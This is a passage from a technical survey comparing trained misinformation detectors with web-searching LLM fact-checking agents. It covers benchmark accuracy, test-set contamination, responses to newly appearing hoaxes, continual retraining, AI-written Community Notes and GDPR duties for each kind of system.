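| False image | DFFreq | 2026 | 0.94 |
| Mismatch | FKA-Owl | 2024 | 0.44 |
| Mismatch | HAMMER | 2023 | 0.49 |
| Mismatch | GPT-5-mini | 2025 | 0.53 |

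DFFreq's score shows that a trained detector can work very well on a collection it was not trained on. MVSS-Net, the oldest detector in the table, scored 0.86, so age alone does not explain the failures.

HAMMER's 0.49 is consistent with guessing. UnivFD's 0.31 is much too low for that. On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of the recall for false posts and the recall for real ones, so UnivFD's two recalls add up to 0.62. If it gave an answer for every post, then

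share of real images flagged − share of false images flagged = 1 − 0.62 = 0.38

UnivFD would thus have flagged real images more often than false ones, by 38 percentage points. Reversing all its answers would give an accuracy of 0.69. The paper doesn't explain this result, but there are several possible causes:

- **Swapped labels.** The detector's code may use 1 for "real" where the test program reads it as "fake".
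- **A reversed shortcut.** The detector may associate compression or resizing with generated images, while in this collection the real photographs have more of these traces.
- **Missing answers.** If the test counts unreadable outputs as errors, accuracy can fall below 0.50 even though the detector's usable answers are sound. This is most likely with detectors that answer in text, such as FKA-Owl.

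A badly set threshold can't be the only cause, because at worst it makes a detector give every post the same label, which scores exactly 0.50 here.

A simpler explanation for the low scores of HAMMER and FKA-Owl is also that their developers trained them to find manipulated news images and text. A mismatched post that pairs an unaltered photograph with an unaltered caption contains no manipulation for them to find. Their low scores are a reason not to use them for this task, but weak evidence of how well they find new manipulations. Anyone adopting a ready-made detector can catch most of these problems by first testing it on a few dozen labelled posts of the kind they intend to check.

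### Both kinds of system on recent posts

*XFACTA* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,400 posts from X, formerly Twitter, dated January 2024 to April 2025. The 1,200 real posts come from CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC. The 1,200 fake posts were flagged by BBC-certified journalists or by Community Notes, X's system of corrections written and rated by users. The researchers matched the two halves by topic and by the look of the images to remove obvious shortcuts for telling them apart. The table shows each system's percentage accuracy on the 2,160 test posts. The first four systems are trained, and the last three prompt GPT-4o.

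| System | All posts | Real | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOCHEG's classifier | 51.7 | 57.6 | 45.5 |
| SENs | 52.6 | 58.4 | 46.7 |
| SNIFFER | 56.1 | 71.0 | 41.1 |
| HAMMER | 57.2 | 78.2 | 36.1 |
| MMFakeBench's method | 68.2 | 61.5 | 75.6 |
| LEMMA | 77.3 | 63.9 | 90.8 |
| The detector of Xiao and colleagues | 88.8 | 87.2 | 90.4 |

All four trained detectors scored below 60 percent on XFacta. However, SNIFFER and SENs were trained on NewsCLIPpings, whose false image-caption pairs all have genuine captions, whereas many fakes in XFacta contain false text. The date, the source and the kind of falsehood changed together, so the drop can't be attributed to the newer dates alone.

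The prompted systems also had some advantages. Xiao and colleagues chose their detector's searches and prompts using 240 labelled posts from the same collection. The score for MMFakeBench's method leaves out 284 posts for which the method gave no clear answer. Since the real posts all come from large news organisations, their tone may still help a language model recognise them.

Web search made a large difference, mainly by confirming real posts. On the 240 development posts, GPT-4o without evidence labelled 90.8 percent of the fakes correctly but only 50.8 percent of the real posts. When it was given the results of a web search for the post's text, its accuracy rose to 97.5 percent on real posts and fell to 76.7 percent on fakes. The searches excluded the sites the researchers had used to build the collection.

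The ranking reverses on material like SNIFFER's training data. *RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested several systems on 1,000 NewsCLIPpings pairs. SNIFFER scored 86.5 percent, while three web-searching systems built on GPT-4o mini scored much lower: DEFAME 60.8 percent, the paper's own AgentFact 59.7 and LEMMA 58.2. SNIFFER's score was 30 points lower on XFacta than on NewsCLIPpings and LEMMA's was 19 points higher, though LEMMA also had the stronger GPT-4o on XFacta. Because the captions in NewsCLIPpings are genuine, a search tends to confirm the event and may not reveal that the photograph belongs to another story.

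Which kind of system does better depends on the test. A trained detector is the better choice when incoming posts closely match its training set, and an agent is safer when the posts vary and the web has information about them.

### ClaimReview2024+

Braun and colleagues built ClaimReview2024+ to test whether an agent can handle claims that were not in its backbone model's training data. They took the claims from English fact-checks published between November 2023 and January 2025, after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff. They edited out phrases that gave away the verdict, such as "falsely claims", and replaced composite preview images with the originals. The dataset has 129 refuted claims, 89 supported, 61 misleading and 21 labelled not enough information.

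GPT-4o alone labelled 35.2 percent of the newer claims correctly, 27 points below its 62.1 percent on the older AVeriTeC claims. When told to reason step by step, it labelled 31.4 percent of the newer claims correctly. DEFAME, an agent with GPT-4o as its backbone, kept nearly the same accuracy, with 69.7 percent on the newer claims and 70.5 percent on AVeriTeC.

Always answering "refuted" would score 43 percent on ClaimReview2024+, more than GPT-4o scored. But some of GPT-4o's errors are responses that it lacked evidence, which count as wrong whenever the fact-checkers found an answer but do less harm than a confident wrong verdict. GPT-4o's 27-point drop is also an imperfect measure of contamination, because the two tests differ in their claims and in one of their labels, and only ClaimReview2024+ has images.

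DEFAME's score on new claims depends heavily on its underlying model. It scored only 47.7 percent with GPT-4o mini and 48.8 percent with the open model Llama 4 Scout. On the older claims in AVeriTeC, GPT-4o mini was less than two points behind GPT-4o. An agent can therefore seem robust when tested on old claims even if its underlying model is too weak for new ones.

Accuracy on recent claims also depends on the agent's design. Xu and colleagues tested systems on ClaimReview2024+, using three labels and GPT-4o mini in every system. AgentFact scored 67.0 percent, DEFAME 52.1 and LEMMA 14.5. So searching the web does not guarantee good results on recent claims. These results support the claim that agents generalise across time, but only for particular agents with capable backbones.

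### Contamination

Contamination means that a system has had access to the test claims or their published verdicts, for example through its backbone's training data. AVeriTeC's claims end in December 2021, MOCHEG's in May 2022 and VERITE's in January 2023, all before GPT-4o's cutoff. The fact-checks were public, so Braun and colleagues consider it highly likely that GPT-4o was trained on many of these claims and their verdicts.

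*TripleFact* (Xu and Yan, 2025) measured how much contamination could matter in a text-only experiment by deliberately fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on test material. One of its measures multiplies accuracy on newly collected claims by the share of answers that cite at least three sources. This measure rose from 0.62 to 0.85 when the fine-tuning included all the test samples with their labels. The increase shows how much contamination can raise this score, but it doesn't estimate how contaminated existing models are.

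Xu and Yan also test whether a model relies on familiar names. They replace "Pfizer" with the invented "VaxGen", for example, and subtract the accuracy on the original claims from the accuracy on the renamed ones. A negative difference, B, suggests that the model relied on what it remembered about the name. Their overall score combines B with the measure for new claims, R, and a score on claims written by people to fool the model, H:

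score = (1 + B) × (H + R) ÷ 2

Before contamination, B was 0.03, H was 0.40 and R was 0.62, for an overall score of 0.53. With full contamination, B was −0.18, H was 0.52 and R was 0.85, for an overall score of 0.56. The overall score hardly changed because the penalty for memorised names cancelled most of the inflation. The two may not cancel as closely for another model, so the separate values are more informative than the overall score.

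Testing on claims from after the model's training cutoff avoids this problem until a newer model is trained on them. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that a recent fact-check can also concern an old rumour, so a recent publication date doesn't guarantee that the story is new.

An agent can also find the published verdict during the test. Braun and colleagues block fact-checking sites and pages published after the claim, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. A list of blocked sites won't exclude a newspaper article that repeats a fact-checker's findings. Where the date of the claim was missing, Braun and colleagues used the date of the fact-check, so an article that exposed the hoax between the claim and the fact-check could still get through. For RW-Post, Xu and colleagues removed pages from the day of the fact-check onwards, which leaves the same gap. They also removed pictures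 stamped "fake" or "misleading", since a model could read the answer from the image.

*COMMUNITYFACT* shows that open search can produce a large gain that is hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues turned helpful Community Notes from 2025 into 15,992 text-only claims about politics and finance. On the newest 3,578, web search raised the macro-F1 of xAI's Grok-4.3 from 0.539 to 0.838 and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.680 to 0.781. But another model, GPT-5-nano, used a fact-checking site, factcheckcenter.jp, as one of its sources on Japanese politics, so some of the improvement may come from finding existing verdicts. Those verdicts are useful to someone checking an old rumour, but a gain that depends on them doesn't predict how the system will perform before anyone has published a correction.

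### Languages with little web coverage

Singh and colleagues give results for English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese, and English was not always the easiest. With web search, Grok-4.3 scored 0.885 on Japanese politics, 0.861 on English politics and 0.802 on Spanish politics. GPT-5-nano scored 0.836 on Japanese finance but only 0.595 on French finance, a difference that an average over all languages would hide. These two groups have just 127 and 106 test claims, so the difference has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, but it is too large to be only chance.

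These five languages are the most common among the helpful notes the researchers could use, and make up 90 percent of those notes. All five have large news industries, so the results give little indication of accuracy in languages in which few outlets report an event or few people write corrections.

Harris, Ta and colleagues (2026) extend the search-based approach to Urdu in *Multimodal misinformation detection across diverse languages using RAG and LLMs*. They collected 21,715 Urdu news items with images and built a system that searches trusted sites in English, Chinese and Urdu. Its underlying model, Qwen2-VL, has limited support for Urdu, so the system translates the claim and evidence into English before judging them. Translation can lose a pun, idiom or local reference that matters to the verdict.

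Harris and colleagues report a best accuracy of 94.6 percent, but contamination makes this figure hard to interpret for Urdu. The trusted sites include fact-checkers such as Vishvas News, which also supplied false items for the Urdu collection, so a search can return the article that the test label came from. About a quarter of the false items are translations of English fact-checks, and evidence on these may be much easier to find than evidence on rumours that circulate only in Urdu. A fairer test would use recent claims that began in Urdu and block the sites that supplied the labels.

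RW-Post suggests how much accuracy an agent loses when it can't find good evidence. Its 1,268 test claims come from English-language fact-checks by Snopes. With only the post and its image, GPT-4o mini chose the correct label from three options for 34.5 percent of the claims. AgentFact, using the same model and its own searches, reached 57.8 percent. Given the evidence that Snopes had cited, the model reached 83.8 percent. The published recall figures imply that about 64 percent of the claims are false, so always answering "false" would beat AgentFact on accuracy, though not on macro-F1. If evidence is this hard to find in English, an agent will probably do worse where less is published online.

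### New forgeries without a suitable tool

A newly generated image has no earlier copy online, so a reverse image search may return nothing. DEFAME's four tools do not include a detector for generated images. Its backbone model can look for visible flaws, but better generators leave fewer of them.

Adding a forgery detector to a training-free agent brings back distribution shift, since the detector is itself a trained model. On MMFakeBench, UnivFD would give an agent misleading evidence, whereas DFFreq would help it. AgentFact uses the detector DIRE for generated images, so its verdicts on them depend partly on whether DIRE can detect images from the generator used. The agent can weigh the detector's output against other evidence, but for a new image there may be none.

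Replacing a tool is easier in a prompted agent than in a trained one. *MM-VeriAgent* notes that a new type of falsehood would require testing candidate tools again and retraining its agent to use them. The paper does not show that the agent works on unfamiliar generators or kinds of news. A prompted agent avoids the retraining, but its developers still need labelled examples of the new forgery to test whether the replacement tool works.

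## Responding to a false story that has just appeared

Suppose that at nine on a Monday morning someone posts a photograph of brown water running from a tap, with the caption "Chemical leak at the Eastmere waterworks. Don't drink the water." Eastmere is an invented town, and there has been no leak. The photograph is genuine but comes from a 2019 blog post about rusty pipes in another country. The water company publishes its test results at three that afternoon, the local newspaper reports them an hour later, and a fact-checking site posts an article on Tuesday. By the weekend the rumour has spread to three more towns, with new pictures.

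Training-free agents and trained classifiers can both give a verdict on the first post about a false story soon after it appears. An agent can improve its verdict as soon as someone publishes evidence. A classifier that uses only the content of the post will keep giving it the same score unless engineers retrain it.

### The first hour

At first the classifier can only compare the post with patterns from its training data. That may be enough, since new rumours often resemble old ones. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, Renée DiResta (2026) lists dead voters, destroyed ballots and suspicious machines among the election stories that return year after year with new details. A classifier trained on earlier water scares might flag the Eastmere post. It might also flag a genuine warning, because the wording and pictures would be similar.

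An agent with reverse image search can find the 2019 blog post and show that the photograph is not of Eastmere. This doesn't settle whether there has been a leak, since people also illustrate true stories with old pictures. The most useful answer at half past nine is that the picture is old and that there is no evidence yet about the leak. A system that has to give the whole post a single label can't report both findings, and a reader who sees "false" may conclude that the water is safe before anyone has tested it.

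A search for the leak itself finds either nothing or copies of the rumour, and an agent can mistake the copies for confirmation. Suppose a report of a leak is three times as likely to appear if the leak is real as if it is not. Five independent reports would then multiply the odds of a leak by 3⁵, or 243, but five pages repeating the same post would multiply them only by 3. To tell these cases apart, the agent has to compare links, wording and times of publication.

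A lack of supporting evidence can also mislead. GPT-4o without tools rejected the true caption of the Fico photograph for this reason. Missing reports count against a story only if someone would have reported it by then. A claim of a nationwide power cut is suspicious if no news of it has appeared after an hour, but a leak in a small town would normally go unreported for that long. As DiResta points out, someone who knows the circumstances has to investigate and explain them, and on election day the officials who could do so are busy running the election.

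Tests on old claims do not reveal this limit. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a "real-time" system that searches the live web with a small model, Qwen3-4B. It reached 76.4 percent accuracy on AVeriTeC, more than earlier systems with much larger models. But AVeriTeC's claims end in 2021, so by 2025 people had had years to publish evidence about them.

### RealTiCheck and claims less than a day old

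Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, tested an agent on fresh claims and compared it with professionals. Their system, RealTiCheck, follows a fixed order of steps:

1. A language model writes five questions about the claim, some of which should lead to evidence against it.
2. The program takes the first ten search results for each question. Users can restrict the search to news sites they choose.
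3. It splits the articles into passages and checks which of them bear on the claim.
4. It combines the findings, and counts the claim as supported if the share of supporting evidence reaches a set threshold.

RealTiCheck labels claims "supported" or "not supported" by the sources, not true or false. On existing benchmarks it reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. Restricting the evidence to mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9 percent, restricting it to relevant documents by 14.7 percent, and doing both by 19.1 percent. A simple majority vote among the pieces of evidence often did worse than an adjustable threshold.

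For the second test, Arya and colleagues hired seven professional fact-checkers, who judged 174 claims over six days. Each claim was less than 24 hours old, and the fact-checkers used the evidence available at the time. For "supported" verdicts, RealTiCheck's precision was 0.88 with a threshold of 75 percent, and its F1 was 0.83 with a threshold of 25 percent. The higher threshold suits routine work, where a wrong "supported" does the most harm, and the lower one catches more of the supported claims.

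*AI szuka dowodów dla dziennikarzy. Jak wypadła w teście?* (2026), a review by the Polish fact-checking site Sprawdzam To, reports less flattering details. Two fact-checkers judged each of the 174 claims, and a third person decided the 47 on which they disagreed. On the other 127, RealTiCheck's F1 for "supported" was 0.87. The university's press release gave 87 percent as the rate of agreement with fact-checkers, which is a different measure. At one threshold, the fact-checkers agreed with 84 percent of the "supported" verdicts but contradicted about 70 percent of the "not supported" ones.

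If those last two figures cover all 174 claims, they also reveal how many claims had support. Let s be the share of claims that RealTiCheck labelled "supported". The share that had support according to the fact-checkers is then

p = 0.84s + 0.70(1 − s)

which lies between 70 and 84 percent whatever the value of s. A program that always answered "supported" would have a precision of p, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2p ÷ (1 + p), or between 0.82 and 0.91. RealTiCheck's F1 of 0.83 is therefore no clear improvement on answering "supported" every time. Its precision of 0.88 at the stricter threshold is better than that program's, by somewhere between 4 and 18 points.

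The study is good evidence that an agent can find support for true news within a day, but much weaker evidence that one can expose false news, because so few of the claims lacked support. For the Eastmere post, the right answer is "not supported" both at ten in the morning, when nobody has reported anything, and at five in the afternoon, when the test results contradict the rumour. An editor would want to know whether the rumour had been contradicted or there was no evidence yet. DEFAME's labels can separate the two cases, since its verdict could change from "not enough information" to "refuted".

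RealTiCheck also wrongly accepted claims that its evidence only partly supported. Sprawdzam To gives the example of a claim about the number of people at a protest, where the program finds an article that confirms the protest but gives no number. Arya and colleagues tested RealTiCheck on English claims with American sources. The system handles only text, so it could not have traced the photograph of the tap.

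### Changing an agent on the same day

The builders of a training-free agent can respond to the Eastmere story on Monday afternoon by making the following changes. None requires training, but each can introduce new errors.

The builders could change the prompt to tell the model to report "no evidence yet" separately from "false", or to treat pages that cite the same post as one source. Prompts can also correct outdated knowledge. Columbia Journalism Review found that one AI system writing corrections for X placed an incident of September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". Including today's date and the names of current office-holders in the prompt might prevent such mistakes. However, a stricter rule about missing evidence would apply to every claim, so the model may return "not enough information" where the old prompt produced correct verdicts.

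Adding the water company's website as a source would let the agent find the test results an hour before the newspaper reports them. RealTiCheck's filter for mainstream news improved the benchmark scores, but it would delay the agent here. A new source may also be unreliable or block automated readers.

If someone generates a picture of a burst pipe at the waterworks, the agent may need a new tool to detect generated images. The builders must check that the model calls the detector in the right format and doesn't treat a weak score as proof. Additional tools can also confuse a small model, as *MM-VeriAgent* found with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Agents trained to use tools may have to be retrained.

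Switching the agent's backbone model takes one line of code and can change the verdict on any claim, so it needs the most testing.

Builders can quickly test a new prompt or tool by rerunning a few hundred older claims with the old and new versions of the agent. Both versions should receive the same saved search results, so that changes in the web don't affect the comparison. If the new prompt or tool affects which pages the agent finds, the builders also need to run live searches. The test claims should include true ones that initially had little coverage, because a prompt written in response to a hoax can easily make the agent too ready to label claims false.

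### Retraining the classifier during the first week

A classifier's developers cannot start without labels, and for most of Monday nobody knows the right one. The classifier therefore depends on the same investigators as the agent. Once the water company publishes its results, that one finding is enough to label hundreds of copies of the rumour.

The developers also need true posts about Eastmere, such as the newspaper's report and residents' questions about the water. If all the Eastmere examples were false, the network could learn to treat the word "Eastmere" as a sign of a false post. EANN's event discriminator was meant to reduce this problem.

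Training on the new posts alone can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses abilities it learned earlier because nothing in the new data maintains them. The simplest remedy is to retrain on all the old and new posts together, but this takes more computation and requires the developers to keep the old posts. Replay takes less computation than full retraining because it mixes only a small sample of old posts into the new training data.

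Before releasing a new version, the developers should run it and the old version on the same set of older posts. Let b be the number of posts that only the old version gets right, c the number that only the new version gets right, and N the size of the set. The change in accuracy is (c − b) ÷ N, with a standard error of about √(b + c) ÷ N. If b is 40, c is 22 and N is 1,000, accuracy has fallen by 1.8 points with a standard error of 0.8, so the loss is probably real. The developers should repeat the comparison for each type of falsehood, because accuracy can fall slightly on average but sharply on one type, such as miscaptioned photographs.

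They also need to check the decision threshold, because retraining can shift all the scores up or down. In a cautious release, the new version first scores live posts without acting on them, then handles a small share of the traffic, while the old version is kept ready in case false alarms increase. The retraining itself may take only hours, but with labelling and checks an update could easily take until the end of the week. By then, the update will mainly help against the variants about other towns.

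### Learning from few or no new labels

Few-shot methods give a model a few examples instead of a full training set. For an agent or a prompted model, the examples can go directly into the prompt, as in the tests by Ding and colleagues. The examples alone may not help much with a new event. In *Collaborative Evolution*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-8B two real and two fake posts from the test events. The model's accuracy rose from 56.2 to 62.2 percent on Twitter16, a collection of tweets about news events, but only from 53.5 to 54.9 percent on PHEME.

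Their own system, MRCD, uses a large and a small language model that teach each other. The small model, RoBERTa, has been trained on labelled posts about past events. The large model has no such training but can read retrieved material. For a new event without any labels, MRCD works in rounds:

1. For each post, the program retrieves four similar news items from a search engine and a news archive. It gives each item a random label, "realistic" or "unrealistic", and adds Wikipedia text about the people and places in the post.
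2. The large model judges the post with this material in its prompt, and the small model judges it separately.
3. If the two agree and the small model's confidence is at least 0.8, the post and its label go into a "clean" pool. All other posts go into a "noisy" pool.
4. The small model trains on the clean pool. The large model receives clean posts as its new examples, and both judge the noisy posts again.

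After three rounds, the small model labels whatever remains in the noisy pool. Zhou and colleagues use random labels in the first step, relying on earlier findings that similar subject matter in the examples matters more than correct labels. In their test, examples retrieved this way worked slightly better than correctly labelled posts from the old training data.

The PHEME test used 469 posts about the Germanwings plane crash, and training used earlier events. RoBERTa alone reached 71.4 percent accuracy, and MRCD with Llama3-8B reached 78.8 percent. On 1,426 posts from Twitter16, RoBERTa reached 64.4 percent and MRCD reached 77.2 percent. Most of the gain came from the repeated training. Without it, MRCD's accuracy fell to 71.7 percent on PHEME and 67.8 percent on Twitter16, whereas removing the search engine lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

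Accuracy eventually falls with more rounds. On Twitter16 the small model's accuracy was 77.2 percent after three rounds, 74.3 after four and 71.1 after five. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to wrong labels entering the clean pool. Their figures suggest that the program also relabelled posts already in the pool, a step missing from the published algorithm. The pool had 763 posts at 87.9 percent accuracy after round three and 798 at 75.8 percent after round four, so the number of wrong labels grew from about 92 to 193 although only 35 posts had joined. A team working on a real event would not have the true labels it needs to know that it should stop after round three.

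The experiment's conditions also differ from those on the day a false story appears. The Germanwings crash happened in 2015, so Wikipedia's article about it was complete long before the test, and Llama3's training data probably covered the crash. MRCD processes only text, and it needs a large batch of posts about the event, which may not exist in the first hour.

*Lifelong Evolution* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a continuing series of events with a system called C²EFND. The system does use human labels, but it selects which posts people label. The first batch is the 10 percent of an event's posts that differ most from those already labelled. Later batches, of 5 percent each, are noisy posts on which the small model is least confident. The experiments used 20 percent of each event's posts for training and validation, which is about 94 posts for the Germanwings crash.

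To limit forgetting, the small model minimises

L = L_new + λ₁ L_replay + λ₂ L_distil

with λ₁ set to 1 and λ₂ to 0.4. The first term is the classification loss on the new event. L_replay is the same kind of loss on a memory of older labelled posts. L_distil is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the previous version and the new one on those older posts, so it penalises the model for changing its earlier judgements. The memory has room for 400 posts. When it overflows, the program sorts the posts into 400 clusters by content and keeps the one nearest the centre of each.

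C²EFND also changes the large model's weights, so it isn't training-free. For each event, it adds a small block of new weights to one layer of Llama3-8B and trains that block on facts from Wikipedia and the human-labelled posts, leaving earlier blocks unchanged. Another small network chooses the two most suitable blocks for each input. C²EFND uses only human labels for this training, because a wrong machine-made label would be stored in the model's weights.

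The five PHEME events were in date order, from the unrest in Ferguson to the Germanwings crash. C²EFND had the highest accuracy on most events in PHEME and Twitter16. Among the baselines, RoBERTa trained on one event at a time reached 68.8 percent on the Germanwings posts. In the MRCD paper, a RoBERTa trained on thousands of posts about earlier events and none about the crash reached 71.4 percent. The test posts are not identical, but the comparison suggests that under a hundred labelled posts about a new event can be nearly as useful as several thousand older ones. Labelling the new posts would take almost 16 hours at ten minutes each, or far less if most repeat a few claims.

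### Two builders' accounts from late 2026

Training-free systems already correct new stories in public. On X, Community Notes appear under a post once enough raters with differing viewpoints find them helpful. X has accepted notes from AI systems since July 2025. According to the news site Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

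DiResta built such a system for the American midterm elections. It watches for requests for notes on election posts and looks for evidence. Several models sort the requests, draft notes and check each other's drafts, and DiResta approves each note before it goes to the raters. Claims about polling hours or identification rules are relatively easy to check, since official sites list them. Rumours about something that has just happened are harder, because even when an official has replied on Facebook or X, the bot often has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker repeats the reply on a page it can read.

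A correct note may still never appear. DiResta describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, based on screenshots of changing totals on the Associated Press website. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed it, and people and AI systems submitted notes, but none passed the rating process. On a platform with such a process, readers may see a correct verdict long after it is reached.

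In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Mike Caulfield (2026) describes an agent that checked 82 photographs from X overnight without supervision. He built it in about a month, drawing on eight years of work on automated fact-checkers, and tuned it on a couple of hundred examples. Many of the checks reused older fact-checks because the picture was a copy or variation of one already debunked. The Eastmere variants at the end of the week would be such cases.

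In other checks, the agent found new evidence. One post supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying the game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent identified Xbox copies of the game in the background and found an announcement that this version would only go on sale in June 2005. It also found an interview that placed the pair's first meeting around 2009. A days-old fake can therefore be easy to refute if it contradicts facts recorded years ago. The agent could not read SynthID, a hidden watermark in some AI-generated images, so Caulfield checked a couple of photographs for it by hand in about thirty seconds.

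Accounts like these show that one person can build a working agent, and they reveal obstacles that benchmarks leave out, such as the raters on X. But they can't establish how accurate the agents are. Caulfield calls the results brilliant and says they still need human validation, but he judged his own system and gives no count of errors. Even if he had found no errors in 82 checks, the true error rate could be up to about 3.6 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level. His prediction that by mid-2027 all fact-checkers will be supervising a largely automated process goes well beyond this evidence.

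### Measuring the speed of a response

A team can measure its own system by running it on every new story it encounters, true or false, and repeating the check after an hour, a day and a week. Invented results for 40 stories might look like this:

| Time since the story appeared | Definite verdicts | Correct | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10 | 7 | 30 (75%) |
| One day | 28 | 25 | 12 (30%) |
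| One week | 36 | 34 | 4 (10%) |

**Time to first correct verdict** is the time from a story's first appearance to the first correct verdict that the system does not later abandon. For a classifier, this includes labelling, retraining and release. The median is better than the mean because some stories never receive a correct verdict. Here the median lies between an hour and a day. The sample has to include true stories, since otherwise a system that calls everything false would have a time of zero.

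The share of abstentions should appear next to the accuracy of the definite verdicts, which rises from 70 to 94 percent in the table. A high share is often appropriate in the first hour. If it is still high after a week, when evidence exists, the search or prompt probably needs work.

**Errors later reversed** are wrong definite verdicts that the system or an editor later corrected. If all three wrong verdicts from the first hour had been corrected by the next day, the reversal rate would be 3 out of 10. The team should separately count uncorrected errors and correct verdicts that the system changed to wrong ones.

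A verdict can also fit the evidence available at the time and later prove wrong. The professionals in the RealTiCheck study judged claims by what was available that day, while a later review would also use everything published since. Recording both judgements helps show whether an error came from poor reasoning or missing evidence. To do this, the team has to save the search results and the system version with every verdict.

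## What data protection law asks of each

An agent needs no archive of labelled posts, so its owner has less to do under data protection law before launch than a classifier's owner. But European law also applies to checking a single post about a person, and an agent usually passes that post to more companies than a classifier does, so its owner has more to do for every check.

Little research compares these burdens. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 215 papers from 2019 to 2024 and lists privacy-preserving implementations among the critical gaps.

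### The rules for both kinds of system

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025) explains that even public social media posts qualify if they could identify someone. Collecting, storing, scoring and publishing a post all count as processing, as does sending it to a search engine.

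The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it is responsible for compliance. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions, under a contract. A company that hosts a language model is usually a processor if it only returns answers to its customer. If it also uses the customer's prompts to improve its own products, it becomes a controller for that use.

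Every controller needs one of six lawful bases. Consent is rarely practical when the posts come from thousands of strangers, so private companies often rely on "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out three conditions for this basis:

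- The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real.
- The processing is necessary, and no less intrusive method would do.
- The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

Protecting readers from false health stories would normally count as a legitimate interest, but it is harder to show that the processing is necessary. A classifier's developers must justify using 100,000 posts if 5,000 would do, and an agent's owner must justify including someone's name in a search query. The same reasoning underlies data minimisation, the duty to process no more personal data than the purpose requires.

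The GDPR sets stricter rules for special categories of data, which include political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. It prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, and a lawful basis is still required. Much of what fact-checkers examine concerns politics or health. Oh and colleagues write that, under recent rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, the stricter rules apply whenever such an attribute could be inferred, even if the inference is wrong. A false rumour about someone's illness therefore needs the same protection as a true one.

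A controller that obtains personal data from a source other than the person concerned normally has to inform that person within a month. People can object to processing based on legitimate interests and, in some circumstances, demand erasure. Sending data outside the European Economic Area requires a further safeguard, such as standard contract clauses or a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately. The Commission's 2023 decision on the United States covers only companies that joined a certification scheme. The Court of Justice struck down the two decisions that preceded it, so an owner should check that it is still in force before relying on it.

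### Research and journalism

The GDPR gives universities more freedom than companies to use personal data. A university with a statutory research mandate can use public interest as its lawful basis, and researchers can reuse data collected for another purpose and keep it longer. Article 89 also allows limits on some individual rights where exercising them would seriously impair the research. Researchers must adopt safeguards, such as removing names when the study doesn't need them. These provisions suit someone comparing detectors on a test set, but they do not automatically cover a company that later sells the detector.

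Article 85 of the GDPR requires each member state to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including for journalism. National laws differ considerably, but they can exempt journalists from many of the GDPR's rules. The exemption depends on the purpose of the work, so the same software may be lawful in a newsroom and unlawful elsewhere. A newspaper that checks a rumour before reporting on it has a good case for the exemption in most countries, whether it uses a classifier or an agent, but a platform that scores every post its users write has a much weaker one.

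### Collecting posts for a classifier

Developers who collect posts are subject to data protection law, copyright law and the platform's terms of use, and permission under one is not permission under the others. The EU's copyright directive allows research organisations to mine text and data to which they have lawful access, and a platform's contract cannot remove that right. Companies can mine too, but rightholders may opt out, for instance through a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that automated programs should not visit. Oh and colleagues conclude from a study of Reddit that a research organisation can override the platform's restrictions but a commercial developer is bound by them, and that the GDPR applies to both.

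Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers another way to get data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data, and a wider group, including researchers at non-profit bodies, can obtain data already public on the platform. In both cases the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, and the researchers must be independent of commercial interests. Testing how well a classifier finds election hoaxes could therefore qualify, but building a training set for a commercial product would not.

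Oh and colleagues propose PETLP (privacy-by-design, extract, transform, load and present), a framework centred on a data protection impact assessment, which describes the processing, its risks and the safeguards against them. They consider this assessment effectively mandatory for AI research on social media. Researchers start it before collecting any data and revise it as they clean the data, train the model and publish. For example, a team that began with captions and later added comments would have to reconsider whether it needed the comments.

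Removing names does not make such a collection anonymous. The communities people join, how they comment and the accounts they connect with can still identify them, and anyone can put a distinctive sentence into a search engine to look for the original post. The anonymised account numbers in AMG therefore reduce the risk of identification, but the GDPR still applies to the posts.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October 2026, suggest narrow collection criteria, filters for unwanted categories of data and, where possible, synthetic data. If a contractor scrapes posts on a developer's documented instructions, the developer is generally the controller. If the developer reuses an existing collection, such as a published dataset, the developer and whoever built the collection are in principle each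 responsible for their own processing.

Informing every author may be impossible or take disproportionate effort, in which case the GDPR allows an exception. The EDPB warns controllers outside research, statistics and archiving not to rely on this exception routinely.

The draft covers only private organisations that scrape data to train generative AI. It would apply directly to a company that scrapes posts to fine-tune a vision-language model that writes explanations, but not to one training a small fusion classifier that outputs a score. Nor would it cover an agent that reads web pages without training on them. The underlying GDPR duties still apply in all these cases, and according to an IAPP commentary, *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, parts of the advice are likely to carry over to scraping for other purposes.

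Developers who keep old posts so that a retrained classifier doesn't forget what it learned earlier must justify storing them and respond to erasure requests for as long as they hold the posts. An agent's developers have far fewer posts to manage, although the labelled examples they use to choose tools or test prompts are personal data too.

### When the trained model is personal data

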